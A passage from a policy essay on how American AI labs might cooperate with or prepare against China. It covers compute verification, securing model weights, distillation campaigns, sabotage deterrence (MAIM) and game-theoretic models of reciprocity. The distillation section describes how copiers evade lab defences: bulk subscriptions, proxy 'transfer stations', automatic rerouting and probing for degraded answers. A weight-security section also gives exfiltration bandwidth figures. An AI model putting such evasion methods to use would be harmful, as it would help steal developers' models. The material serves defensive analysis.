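A small hidden site would be slow, though. Suppose the banned training run needs 500,000 chips for three months. With 50,000 it would take 30 months. If whistleblowers and intelligence agencies each had an independent 20% chance of finding the site every six months, they would have ten chances between them in that time, which brings the probability of detection back up to 89%. Inspectors can therefore miss some chips, as long as the number missing is small enough that cheating takes a long time.

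Better training methods would weaken this protection. Suppose the computing power the hidden site needed fell about fourfold a year, the rate Amodei gave for the cost of AI, and the site could adopt each improvement as it came. It would then finish in about 13 months, and the two remaining checks would have about four chances to find it, with a 59% chance of success overall. The agreement would have to lower the training limit regularly and keep improving the chip count. Even a perfectly enforced limit could miss the danger, since limiting computing power does not necessarily limit what a model can do, as Baker and colleagues warn.

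### Testing the checks before a treaty

A lab can work on these problems without waiting for a treaty. It could let outsiders test the proposed equipment in one of its data centres, publish the design and invite Chinese engineers to try to defeat the equipment. The trial could use an old or public model so that it revealed little about the lab's latest work. In return, the lab could ask a Chinese developer to run the same trial.

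This also has a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit it with helping progress on arms control agreements. The two governments had to arrange those visits, and a Chinese team would likewise need the US government's permission to visit an American AI data centre. But a lab could run the first trial on its own, and a Chinese lab could repeat it from the published design without anyone crossing a border.

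## Preparing for a China that refuses

A published design for checking data centres achieves little if no Chinese lab repeats the trial. If Beijing rejects that offer and every other serious one, an American lab could still prepare in many ways that don't need Chinese consent. Some would protect Americans without harming China, but others would give Beijing new reasons to be afraid.

### Which preparations look like threats

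In "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma" (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that arming alarms a state's rivals least when they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defending is easier than attacking. A border fortress can't be used to invade a neighbour, so a government that builds fortresses instead of tanks shows that it mainly wants to defend itself. If attacking is easier than defending, even peaceful governments are tempted to strike first.

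A defensive measure can still be threatening. During the Cold War, each superpower relied on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Missile defenses for cities would have weakened the other side's ability to retaliate, even though they could not hurt anyone by themselves. A lab therefore has to ask how a measure would affect China's safety, as well as whether it is defensive in form.

| Preparation | Effect on China | Can Beijing see that it is defensive? |
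|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | Stops theft | Mostly, but secrecy also hides what the lab is building |
| Blocking distillation | Stops copying | Yes, if the lab only restricts its own service |
| Fixing software flaws | Protects Chinese users of the same software | Yes, if the lab publishes the fixes |
| Verification research | None | Yes, if the designs are public |
| Customer bans | Cut off useful models | Partly |
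| Chip denial | Slows Chinese AI | No |
| Offensive military work | Adds to the weapons China faces | No |
| Sabotage | Delays or destroys Chinese AI projects | No |

The first four measures offer protection without threatening China much. Customer bans and chip denial weaken China whether or not it attacks anyone. Beijing also can't tell whether Washington wants the extra lead for safety work or for permanent dominance, and Amodei's September essay gave it reason to suspect both. A customer ban is milder than chip denial because Anthropic justifies it by the risk of spying, but it covers furniture retailers as well as military suppliers.

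Offensive work is the hardest to make reassuring, because an intruder in a power company's network looks much the same whether the aim is to gather information or to prepare to cut off the electricity. A private company can't lawfully sabotage a Chinese data centre, so a lab's decision is whether to build tools for government agencies that might do so.

Beijing learns little from a lab having a dual-use model like Mythos. It can learn more from what the lab does with the software flaws the model finds. Reporting them to the software's maker helps fix them for everyone, whereas secretly giving them to an intelligence agency leaves them unfixed.

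### Locking up the weights

Somebody who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's permission and remove its safeguards. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, set out five security levels according to the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
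| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A lab that expects Beijing to refuse cooperation should work toward the last two levels. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, the security company that helped write it, lists 38 distinct ways to attack. They include bribing staff as well as breaking into computers, so better software can't solve the whole problem.

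The lab could start by finding every copy of the weights and deleting those it doesn't need. It would then keep the rest on a few monitored systems, cut the number of people with access, and require two of them to approve any transfer. It should have outside specialists try to steal the weights, and allow them to target its employees and suppliers too.

A lab can slow the theft of a model's weights by limiting outgoing traffic, and customers would still get their answers because text is much smaller than weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need about 12 days at 1 megabyte a second, which gives the lab much longer to notice. The limit has to cover every route out of the building, including hard drives carried out by hand.

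The labs' public statements suggest that their defences fall far short of stopping the best-resourced Chinese hackers. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic says it is highly protected against most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but its standard excludes some insiders. AI Lab Watch also reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security levels from roughly SL2 to SL4, with the highest for models that can do AI research almost without people. Google DeepMind's levels are recommendations rather than commitments, and both companies may have changed their policies since these undated summaries were written.

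A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the frontier labs at about SL3, an outsider's judgement that fits the companies' own statements. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used access meant for a contractor to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is less serious than stealing its weights, but the breach shows how a lab's precautions can fail because of a supplier.

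SL5 is unlikely soon, since *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is only the first revision of a standard for it. AI Lab Watch argues that even a safety-minded company shouldn't adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. That is a good argument for a legal requirement covering every frontier lab, but a weak reason to stay at SL3.

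Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the know-how that makes models better, which a spy might pick up from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to this know-how and identifies 44 ways to attack it. A lab therefore needs to decide which results employees may discuss outside their team, without also making its safety research secret.

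### Making distillation less rewarding

Even if a lab secures its weights perfectly, competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on the answers the lab sells. The fullest public account of this threat is NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the September advisory that backed Anthropic's accusations. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and says the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness".

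According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. They send requests through cloud providers and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. When a lab blocks one route, software switches to another. The companies also test the answers they receive to see whether the lab has started degrading them.

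Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. It says that by mid-2025 DeepSeek had distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to train its R1 and V3 models. But those American models came out in August and September 2025, and R1 first appeared that January. DeepSeek could have used them to train later versions. The discrepancy doesn't disprove the campaign, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's claims about how much of any Chinese model's ability comes from copying.

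The agencies want labs to look for accounts that run around the clock, reach their usage limit as soon as they are opened, or behave in sync with many others. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also recommend stronger identity checks and sharing warning signs such as internet addresses and the timing of requests. Sharing helps because a campaign spread across five companies may look harmless to each one.

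A lab could show suspected copiers less of the model's reasoning, vary the style of the answers they get, or quietly switch their accounts to a weaker model. It could also use differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to answers to make extraction harder, though too much noise makes the answers less useful to everybody.

These measures could easily hurt honest customers. Suppose a lab has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts will be innocent. The lab should therefore ask for proof of identity or look for other evidence before secretly giving anyone worse answers. Help Net Security reports that the agencies also want labs to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when they alter a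 model. Otherwise, evaluators might publish results for a model that ordinary customers never use.

A lab should also be careful about how it degrades answers. Withholding its model's reasoning protects its own product, but planting false medical information in the hope that a Chinese model would learn it would be sabotage, and might harm patients. The lab would give up little by publicly promising never to do this, and Chinese officials would have one less thing to fear.

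### Preparing the places an attack would land

Labs can also help power companies, hospitals and software makers withstand cyberattacks. A lab could give them early access to models like Mythos, lend them engineers, and fund fixes for open-source programs that nobody is paid to maintain. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so important users need time to install it before it is published. Chinese hospitals may run the same programs as American ones, so this work can protect people in both countries even if their governments aren't speaking.

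Two strategies from RAND analysts centre on this kind of resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course the technology takes, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The plan includes making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Only the first measure clearly protects the United States without threatening China, because Beijing could see some of the countermeasures as offensive.

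In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience with a formal American commitment not to attack China's AI projects, better intelligence about them, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, with no single advance giving one country control of the others. If he is wrong and AI improves very suddenly, backup systems may not be enough, but they would still help with lesser emergencies, including an accident caused by an American model.

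Verification research is also worth continuing after a refusal. Chinese leaders might change their minds after a serious accident. They would then want an agreement quickly, which would leave engineers too little time to invent and test tamper-proof equipment.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a harsher way to manage without an agreement. "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), which he wrote with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's project rather than let the rival build an AI that could dominate it. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

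*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability would require each state to see enough of its rival's work to recognise a dangerous project, and to be capable of sabotaging it. The clearest warning sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AIs design their successors without human researchers.

Each government would also need a threat it could carry out. It might first secretly sabotage a training run, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres or cut off the supply of chips. Starting with the mildest step gives the other government a chance to stop before anyone dies.

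Finally, each government would have to believe that its rival would carry out its threat, and that holding back would not leave it helpless. A government that thought its rival was bluffing would keep building, and one that expected sabotage even if it stopped would have no reason to stop.

This makes MAIM a strange preparation for an American lab to support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to preserve American competitiveness, but while the United States leads, the most likely target of sabotage is an American data centre. Delaney analyses this case in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and gives a 70% chance that China will expect to be almost powerless if only the United States has superintelligence. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will sabotage American AI and delay it by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk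 a world war.

These estimates multiply to about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, and raising each by ten points would give 39%, while lowering each by ten would give 15%. Even 39% would be poor odds for a plan whose failure could mean a war between nuclear powers.

### Could each side see enough and stop enough?

Critics doubt that governments could observe rivals' AI projects well enough to deter them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold pointed out that counting chips and data centres misses better algorithms, which is why DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials. A government might also mistake a stockpile of chips for a superintelligence project when its rival only wants to expand ordinary cloud services. And spies looking for a dangerous project can steal the methods behind it.

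Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice and respond. They think inspections could eventually supplement spying and sabotage. But MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis, points out that this is circular. A state is supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

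The warning sign is also less clear than it sounds. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where the line is an actual nuclear attack. Amodei already says that AI is speeding up the building of its successors, and a lab could hand over a little more of the work each month without ever crossing an obvious line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter. They argue that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken the grid down. But a company automating its research team would be harder for outsiders to see than a blackout.

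Sabotage might not stop a project. The MIRI essay notes that developers can return to a saved copy after an attack spoils a training run. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the other's hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still be useful if they make a rival spend money on protection, avoid its riskiest methods and reveal its intentions. That is a reasonable defence of using sabotage to slow a race, but a government that believes its survival is at stake may accept a delay and keep going.

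The historical examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* are not encouraging either. The Allies were already at war with Nazi Germany when they sabotaged its nuclear programme, and the United States was much stronger than Iran and North Korea when it used cyberattacks against them. China, by contrast, could strike back with nuclear weapons.

Mazarr most fears a "hair-trigger balance" in which each side studies the other's AI work for an excuse to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that clear steps of escalation would reduce it. They are right that a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But announcing a policy of sabotage could make an attack easier to justify, and hackers who already have access to a data centre might have to choose between acting early and losing that access.

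The dispute also affects how a lab should protect itself. Delaney says that people who favour sabotage deterrence should not pursue SL5, because such strong security would keep Chinese spies from seeing what a lab was building and make cyberattacks less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects became very hard to hack, deterrence would depend on threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. As with missile defence, stronger security could make the other side feel less safe.

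Leaving models easy to steal is still a bad answer, because criminals and terrorists could get them too. A lab can secure its models' weights and let outside evaluators confirm what the models can do and how much of the lab's research they carry out. Such reports won't satisfy Chinese intelligence, but they could make secrecy less alarming. Abecassis suggests that governments set limits much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. These are easier to watch and disrupt, but such limits would delay many of AI's benefits.

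### Does denial make Beijing more willing to bargain?

Bessent believes that denying China technology gets it to negotiate, and some of Beijing's behaviour supports him. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials wanted Washington to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory as part of a trade deal. A shortage of this memory limits Huawei's output, so China would probably value an offer to relax those controls.

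Beijing has responded differently to some finished chips. In July 2025, soon after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip. In September the *Financial Times* reported that the regulator had told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, the RTX Pro 6000D. China's later refusal of the H200 fits this pattern. Washington can't get much in return for lifting a restriction that Beijing is willing to keep on its own companies.

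A dispute in the autumn of 2025 shows another limit of denial. On 29 September the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced sweeping controls on rare earths, metals required for many electronic and military products. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, each government agreed to suspend its measure for a year. The United States had used its new rule as a bargaining chip, but gained only relief from China's retaliation.

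New pressure doesn't always stop talks. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made the accusation in April 2026, while Trump was preparing to visit Beijing. That summit went ahead. The November summit also went ahead, despite the new rule on remote access to chips. Beijing may have taken part because of the controls, as Garcia Herrero suggests, or in spite of them.

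Denying China technology probably makes Beijing more willing to discuss the controls themselves, as its delegation did in Geneva in 2024. There is no public case of China limiting its own AI in return for relief from controls, or of Washington offering such a trade. The best thing to offer would be something China needs and can't yet make enough of, such as advanced memory, though its value will fall as Chinese factories improve. Bans on Chinese customers offer much less leverage, because Chinese firms can use domestic models instead.

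### When preparation and talks get in each other's way

A lab's preparations for a Chinese refusal can help cause one. If the lab persuades Congress to pass a permanent law denying China chips, American negotiators may be unable to offer chip access in a deal. In 1974, Congress passed the Jackson-Vanik amendment, which tied normal trade with the Soviet Union to freedom of emigration. Moscow rejected the trade agreement the following January. Presidents could later waive the restriction on Russia, but Congress did not end it until 2012, two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed. A lab that supports new controls could ask for an expiry date, or for a provision ending them if China accepts verified limits.

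Offensive cyber work can also make China more suspicious of inspections. If American hackers broke into Chinese data centres to prepare for sabotage and China discovered this during talks, its officials would have good reason to see proposals for inspection as more spying. An American promise not to use the access would hardly help, because Beijing couldn't verify it.

Talks can also delay preparation. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the hacking of American telecoms companies, because it didn't want to upset the trade truce. A lab could make a similar mistake by keeping quiet about a theft to avoid embarrassing its Chinese guests, or by putting off expensive security work until negotiators agreed on a common standard. If the negotiations failed two years later, the lab would just be starting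 work that takes years.

Labs would still need that security work if China signed an agreement. CrowdStrike detected attempts to hack American companies the day after the 2015 deal on hacking between the US and China, and the deal didn't cover criminals. A lab should schedule security upgrades according to what its models can do, and strengthen protection before it trains a more dangerous one. It can adjust its position on chip controls as talks progress.

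## Weighing conciliation against preparation

Good defences let a lab support offers that would otherwise be too dangerous, because less is lost if Beijing takes a concession and gives nothing back. But some defences may make Beijing less likely to reciprocate. A short calculation helps compare the two effects. Its numbers are illustrations, since nobody can measure the value of an AI agreement or the chance of getting one.

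### When an offer is worth making

Let p be the chance that China reciprocates, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it takes the concession and gives nothing. On average, the offer is worth p × G − (1 − p) × L. This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L), so a larger potential loss requires more confidence that China will reciprocate.

Suppose the United States stops its largest training runs for six months and invites China to do the same. If the gain from reciprocation (G) is 10 and the loss if China keeps training (L) is 15, the offer is worth making only if the chance of reciprocation is above 60%. If American labs had already secured their models, and hospitals and power companies had fixed their software, China could do much less harm with what it gained by training during the halt. If these preparations cut L to 3, the required chance would fall to 23%.

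The one-in-three threshold that came from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs follows the same formula, with a gain of 2 and a loss of 1.

### What preparation does to the odds

The calculation so far assumes that preparing leaves p unchanged. If it makes Beijing more suspicious, p falls:

| Situation | p | L | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0.40 | 15 | −5 |
| Preparation makes Beijing a little more suspicious | 0.30 | 3 | +0.9 |
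| Preparation makes Beijing much more suspicious | 0.20 | 3 | −0.4 |

Making no offer is worth zero, so an offer is justified only in the middle row. For someone who starts with p at 0.40, preparation can reduce p by as much as 17 points before the offer is no longer worth making. An optimist who starts at 0.70 would make the offer even without protection, because it would still be worth 2.5. But she should prefer to prepare first unless preparing would push p below 0.42.

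Much of the argument over conciliation is about this effect. Supporters of accommodation think that preparing for a fight convinces Beijing that one is coming, but Bessent thinks China negotiates because the United States denies it technology. The two sides may have different preparations in mind. Securing model weights probably changes p very little, because Beijing would expect any company to do that, but chip denial could raise or lower p a lot.

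Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that when one country holds back, its rival becomes much less likely to race, partly because the rival has less reason to think that racing is its only protection. Even a small effect could change the decision. Under their last set of payoffs, a country that sees a 30% chance of its rival holding back can expect 1.6 points from racing and 1.5 from restraint. If its own restraint would raise that chance to 35%, restraint is worth 1.75 points, while racing is still worth 1.6. But they don't estimate the size of the effect, and a sceptic could reasonably set it at zero.

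### How much one lab can change

A single lab has only a little influence on p, because the Chinese government watches Washington more closely than it watches any lab. If a lab's softer language and safety work raised p by one percentage point, the gain would be 0.01 × (G + L), or 0.13 when L is 3. That would justify a step that gives up almost nothing, such as dropping a hostile phrase from a speech. But a lab that gave up something worth 1 on the same scale would need to raise p by nearly 8 percentage points to break even.

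The lab can also reduce L, and it has more control over that because it can improve its security without persuading anyone in Beijing. At p = 0.30, security work that cuts L by 0.2 is worth 0.14, about as much as the extra percentage point. However, a thief may turn to another lab with worse security.

### What the calculation leaves out

Preparation takes resources, and if those were worth 1 point, the offer worth +0.9 would become a slight loss. But it would be unfair to count the full point against the offer, because a lab needs most of the same security to keep out criminals. The calculation should include the cost of any measure that only makes sense as protection against a broken agreement, such as a reserve of chips for catching up after a halt.

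The calculation also leaves out the possibility that China might do only part of what the offer asks, and the two sides may disagree about whether that happened. Suppose both countries stop training for six months. A supporter of accommodation would see six extra months of safety work. A lead-first advocate may be satisfied because the American lead is intact, but a Chinese negotiator could see six months in which China agreed to stay behind.

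Chinese officials appear to worry that technological competition will be treated as a security threat. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes a post by China's state broadcaster that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. The broadcaster wanted the two countries to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from mere technological competition. Without that distinction, an American lab could see a Chinese limit on open-weight models as a gain for safety while Beijing saw it as a commercial defeat.

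The formula's largest omission is that offers can be repeated. It treats each offer as a one-time bet, but a lab can make a small offer, watch the response and then decide on the next. Even a failed offer can be worth making if what the lab learns from it prevents a larger mistake.

### Where the camps' numbers differ

None of the camps has published its own values for p, G and L. The table gives each camp numbers that fit its arguments, for the same six-month halt:

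| Camp | G | p and L before preparation | Value | p and L after preparation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of accommodation | 20 | 0.50 and 10 | +5 | 0.30 and 3 | +3.9 |
| Lead-first advocate | 10 | 0.20 and 30 | −22 | 0.40 and 5 | +1 |
| Sceptic of fast AI progress | 3 | 0.40 and 2 | 0 | 0.30 and 1 | +0.2 |

The supporter thinks racing is very dangerous, so she places a high value on slowing it. Her L is moderate because she doubts that a short Chinese lead would let Beijing dominate anyone. She expects preparation to frighten Beijing, and by her estimates it does slightly more harm than good.

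For the lead-first advocate, L includes the possibility of lasting Chinese military dominance. He wouldn't offer a halt today on any terms he thinks Beijing would accept. He expects a longer lead to keep the United States ahead even if Beijing breaks the agreement, and to give Beijing more reason to bargain. If he is right about both, the offer he rejects now becomes worth making later.

The sceptic thinks both other camps exaggerate the stakes. If armies and businesses take decades to absorb AI, six months of training matters little whether or not China cheats. In ChinAI, Ding gives further reasons for a low L. He argues that China's military uses civilian technology less efficiently than America's does. He also thinks it unrealistic to divide AI into separate American and Chinese systems, since the American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.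 If American firms can adopt a Chinese model soon after its release, falling behind harms them less, although this wouldn't apply to a model that China kept secret.

With so little at stake, the sceptic's decision depends mostly on side effects. Any preparation that does more than a fifth of a point of harm, such as chip controls that speed up the growth of China's own industry, would cancel the small benefit in the table.

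If the lead-first advocate adopted the supporter's 50% chance of reciprocation, he would still value an unprotected halt at −10. If he instead adopted her lower estimate of the loss, he would value it at −6. He would have to adopt both to break even. New evidence that Beijing is sincere is therefore unlikely to change his mind by itself, because he mainly fears what would happen if the evidence were wrong.

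The supporter is easier to persuade than the opponent. If she accepted his 20% estimate, the value she assigns to the halt would fall from +5 to −4. If China refused a good offer, that should change her view more than his. She would also want to prepare first if she believed, as he does, that preparation makes Beijing more willing to bargain.

The camps disagree much less about offers that risk little. If an incident report has a G of 1 and an L of 0.1, it is worth offering when the chance of a useful response is above 9%, and all three camps put that chance higher. Some offers may carry no loss at all. The Center for American Progress wants both governments to commit to publishing research on aligning and controlling AI. It suggests that Americans might benefit even if only the United States did so, because Chinese developers could build the methods into open-weight models that people use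 everywhere. In that case L is negative, and the offer is worth making whatever the value of p. This can't be true of every method, since some also make a model more capable.

### Tit-for-tat

Once a lab can make more than one offer, it needs a rule for responding to what the other side does. The best-known rule comes from a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod describes in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. He invited experts to submit programs that would play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against one another. In each round, two players who cooperated got $3 each and two who defected got $1 each. If only one defected, it got $5 and the other got nothing.

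Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won Axelrod's first tournament. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won again in a larger tournament whose entrants all knew the first result. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it never starts a conflict, retaliates if the other player starts one, forgives afterwards, and is easy to understand.

Axelrod argued that reciprocal cooperation depends on how long the players expect to deal with each other and doesn't require trust. In the First World War, enemy soldiers who faced each other for months often held their fire as long as the other side did, against their commanders' orders.

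His payoffs show how likely another round must be to deter cheating. Someone who starts cheating against tit-for-tat, and never stops, gets $5 once and $1 in every round after that, compared with $3 a round for cooperating. Cheating is the worse choice if there is always more than a 50% chance of another round. If the victim takes two rounds to notice, the cheat collects $5 twice, and the chance of another round has to be above 71% to deter him. If detection takes four rounds, the chance has to be above 84%. This is one reason verification matters even to players who are willing to retaliate.

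Cooperation also breaks down if the players know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the beginning. Anyone who thinks the first very powerful AI will settle the contest between the US and China expects something close to a last round, even if its date is uncertain. The sceptic expects the two countries to deal with each other for decades, so he has more reason to be optimistic about reciprocity than people who expect powerful AI within two years.

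For a lab, tit-for-tat works best with offers it can make in instalments. It could send a Chinese lab a detailed incident report, wait three months, and match the detail of its next report to what it received. It should respond soon. Axelrod was surprised to find that players who were slow to retaliate did badly, because a player who gets away with several defections learns that defecting works. He recommended quick, moderate responses to suspected breaches of arms agreements. A lab that ignored a year of silence and then denounced its Chinese partners before Congress would be responding too late and too harshly.

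A harder problem is that labs will sometimes misread each other. If two players both follow tit-for-tat and one defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns defecting indefinitely. Each then averages $2.50 a round instead of $3. If a second accident makes them defect at the same time, both keep defecting and get only $1 a round.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) considers several remedies. A generous player sometimes leaves a defection unpunished. A contrite player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating. A player using the Pavlov strategy ignores reciprocity and changes moves after a low score.

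Generosity is appropriate when the evidence is ambiguous. For example, if a Chinese lab sends no incident reports, the American lab can ask why before assuming bad faith. If an American developer's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese company's network, contrition would be the right response. The developer should tell the company what happened, help repair the damage, and keep sharing its own incident reports even if the Chinese side stopped for a while.

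### Osgood's announced concessions

Tit-for-tat is a rule for responding to the other side's last move, so it is less useful when both sides have been defecting for years. One side has to make a friendly move even though the other's last move was hostile. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to do this, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT.

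The magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes Osgood's rules for making concessions. One side should announce each concession publicly before carrying it out, describe it as part of a deliberate policy, and invite the other to reciprocate in some form. The concessions should cover several fields, be unpredictable, and become riskier only as the other side responds. Osgood also insisted that the policy be sincere, because an opponent would soon notice if it wasn't, and that it continue for a long time even without an immediate response.

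In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy specialist Matthew Bunn says that each step to reduce tensions must be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country that takes it, but large enough to convince the adversary that something has changed.

The usual example is President Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963, announcing that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. The two countries soon agreed on a hotline and a treaty banning atmospheric tests. Bunn adds that they made reciprocal cuts in military budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons.

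It is less clear that Kennedy was following Osgood. Bunn says Kennedy knew the book. But McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, said that he himself had heard of GRIT only much later and that Kennedy had planned nothing beyond the speech. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier, so they may have been ready to compromise anyway. The treaty also let both keep testing underground, so neither gave up much.

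The thaw had stalled by the autumn. Moscow had responded and begun making offers of its own, which Washington had to match or appear insincere. But West Germany objected, an election was approaching, and the administration seemed unwilling to make more concessions. An AI lab could face the same problem if a Chinese developer accepted its offer and proposed something bigger that the US government wouldn't allow. Before announcing a first step, the lab should know which second and third steps it could lawfully take.

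A lab might start by publishing its definitions of an incident, then release a full report on one of its own, and later open a data centre to a trial of verification equipment. It would announce a date for each step and the Chinese response it hoped for. Amodei's September essay was much further from Osgood's advice, because it combined its proposal for cooperation with demands for new restrictions on China.

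Antitrust law makes it safer for a lab to offer disclosures and safety tests than to offer a delay and invite competitors to match it. If the lab follows Osgood's advice to surprise the other side, it should still tell the Commerce Department beforehand.

Osgood and Axelrod give different advice on what to do when the other side doesn't reciprocate. Under tit-for-tat, a lab would stop after the first unmatched disclosure, while Osgood would have it continue for some time. A lab can sensibly choose between them based on how much harm each disclosure could do. It can keep publishing harmless definitions for years without an answer, but it should stop sharing sensitive technical details much sooner.

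### Signals that only a sincere party would send

A friendly response may not be sincere, since a government that wants a lasting agreement and one that hopes to exploit it can both sign a vague statement. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) explains how a costly signal can help a sincere party tell them apart. The signal can reassure that party if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

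Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, set out a later version of his model. Two players meet twice, and neither knows whether the other is sincere or hostile. Their payoffs in the second meeting are:

| Type of player | Both cooperate | It exploits the other | Both defect | The other exploits it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

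Both types lose equally if a partner exploits them. But only the hostile type gives something up by not exploiting a partner, so cooperation is a greater sacrifice for it.

The first meeting has the same payoffs multiplied by a number called the stakes. If the stakes are very low, a hostile player will cooperate at first to win trust and then cheat when more is at stake. If they are very high, even a sincere player won't risk cooperating. Between these limits, only sincere players cooperate, so cooperating proves that a player is sincere.

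Let t be the chance each player gives to the other being sincere. The payoffs imply that a hostile player stops pretending once the stakes exceed 2t. If t is below one half, a sincere player will cooperate as long as the stakes are below 2t/(1 − 2t). The useful range depends heavily on trust:

| Initial trust | Lowest stakes that expose a hostile player | Highest stakes a sincere player will risk |
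|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Kydd concluded that sincere players can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other. The table supports this, but it also shows that the range of suitable signals becomes very narrow when trust is low. At 10% trust, a player would have to judge the stakes almost exactly right.

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them students, who played for up to a dollar in the second round. As the model predicted, cooperation was better evidence of sincerity when the first-round stakes were higher. Sincere players made up less than 60% of those who cooperated when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. Pairs of sincere players were most likely to end up cooperating when the stakes were intermediate.

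But they cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and initial trust mattered a great deal. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a sincere partner, sincere pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time, even at intermediate stakes. The players were students matched with strangers for small sums, so the results are weak evidence about governments with decades of history. Still, Washington and Beijing start with a lot of distrust, and one well-chosen gesture from a lab is unlikely to overcome it.

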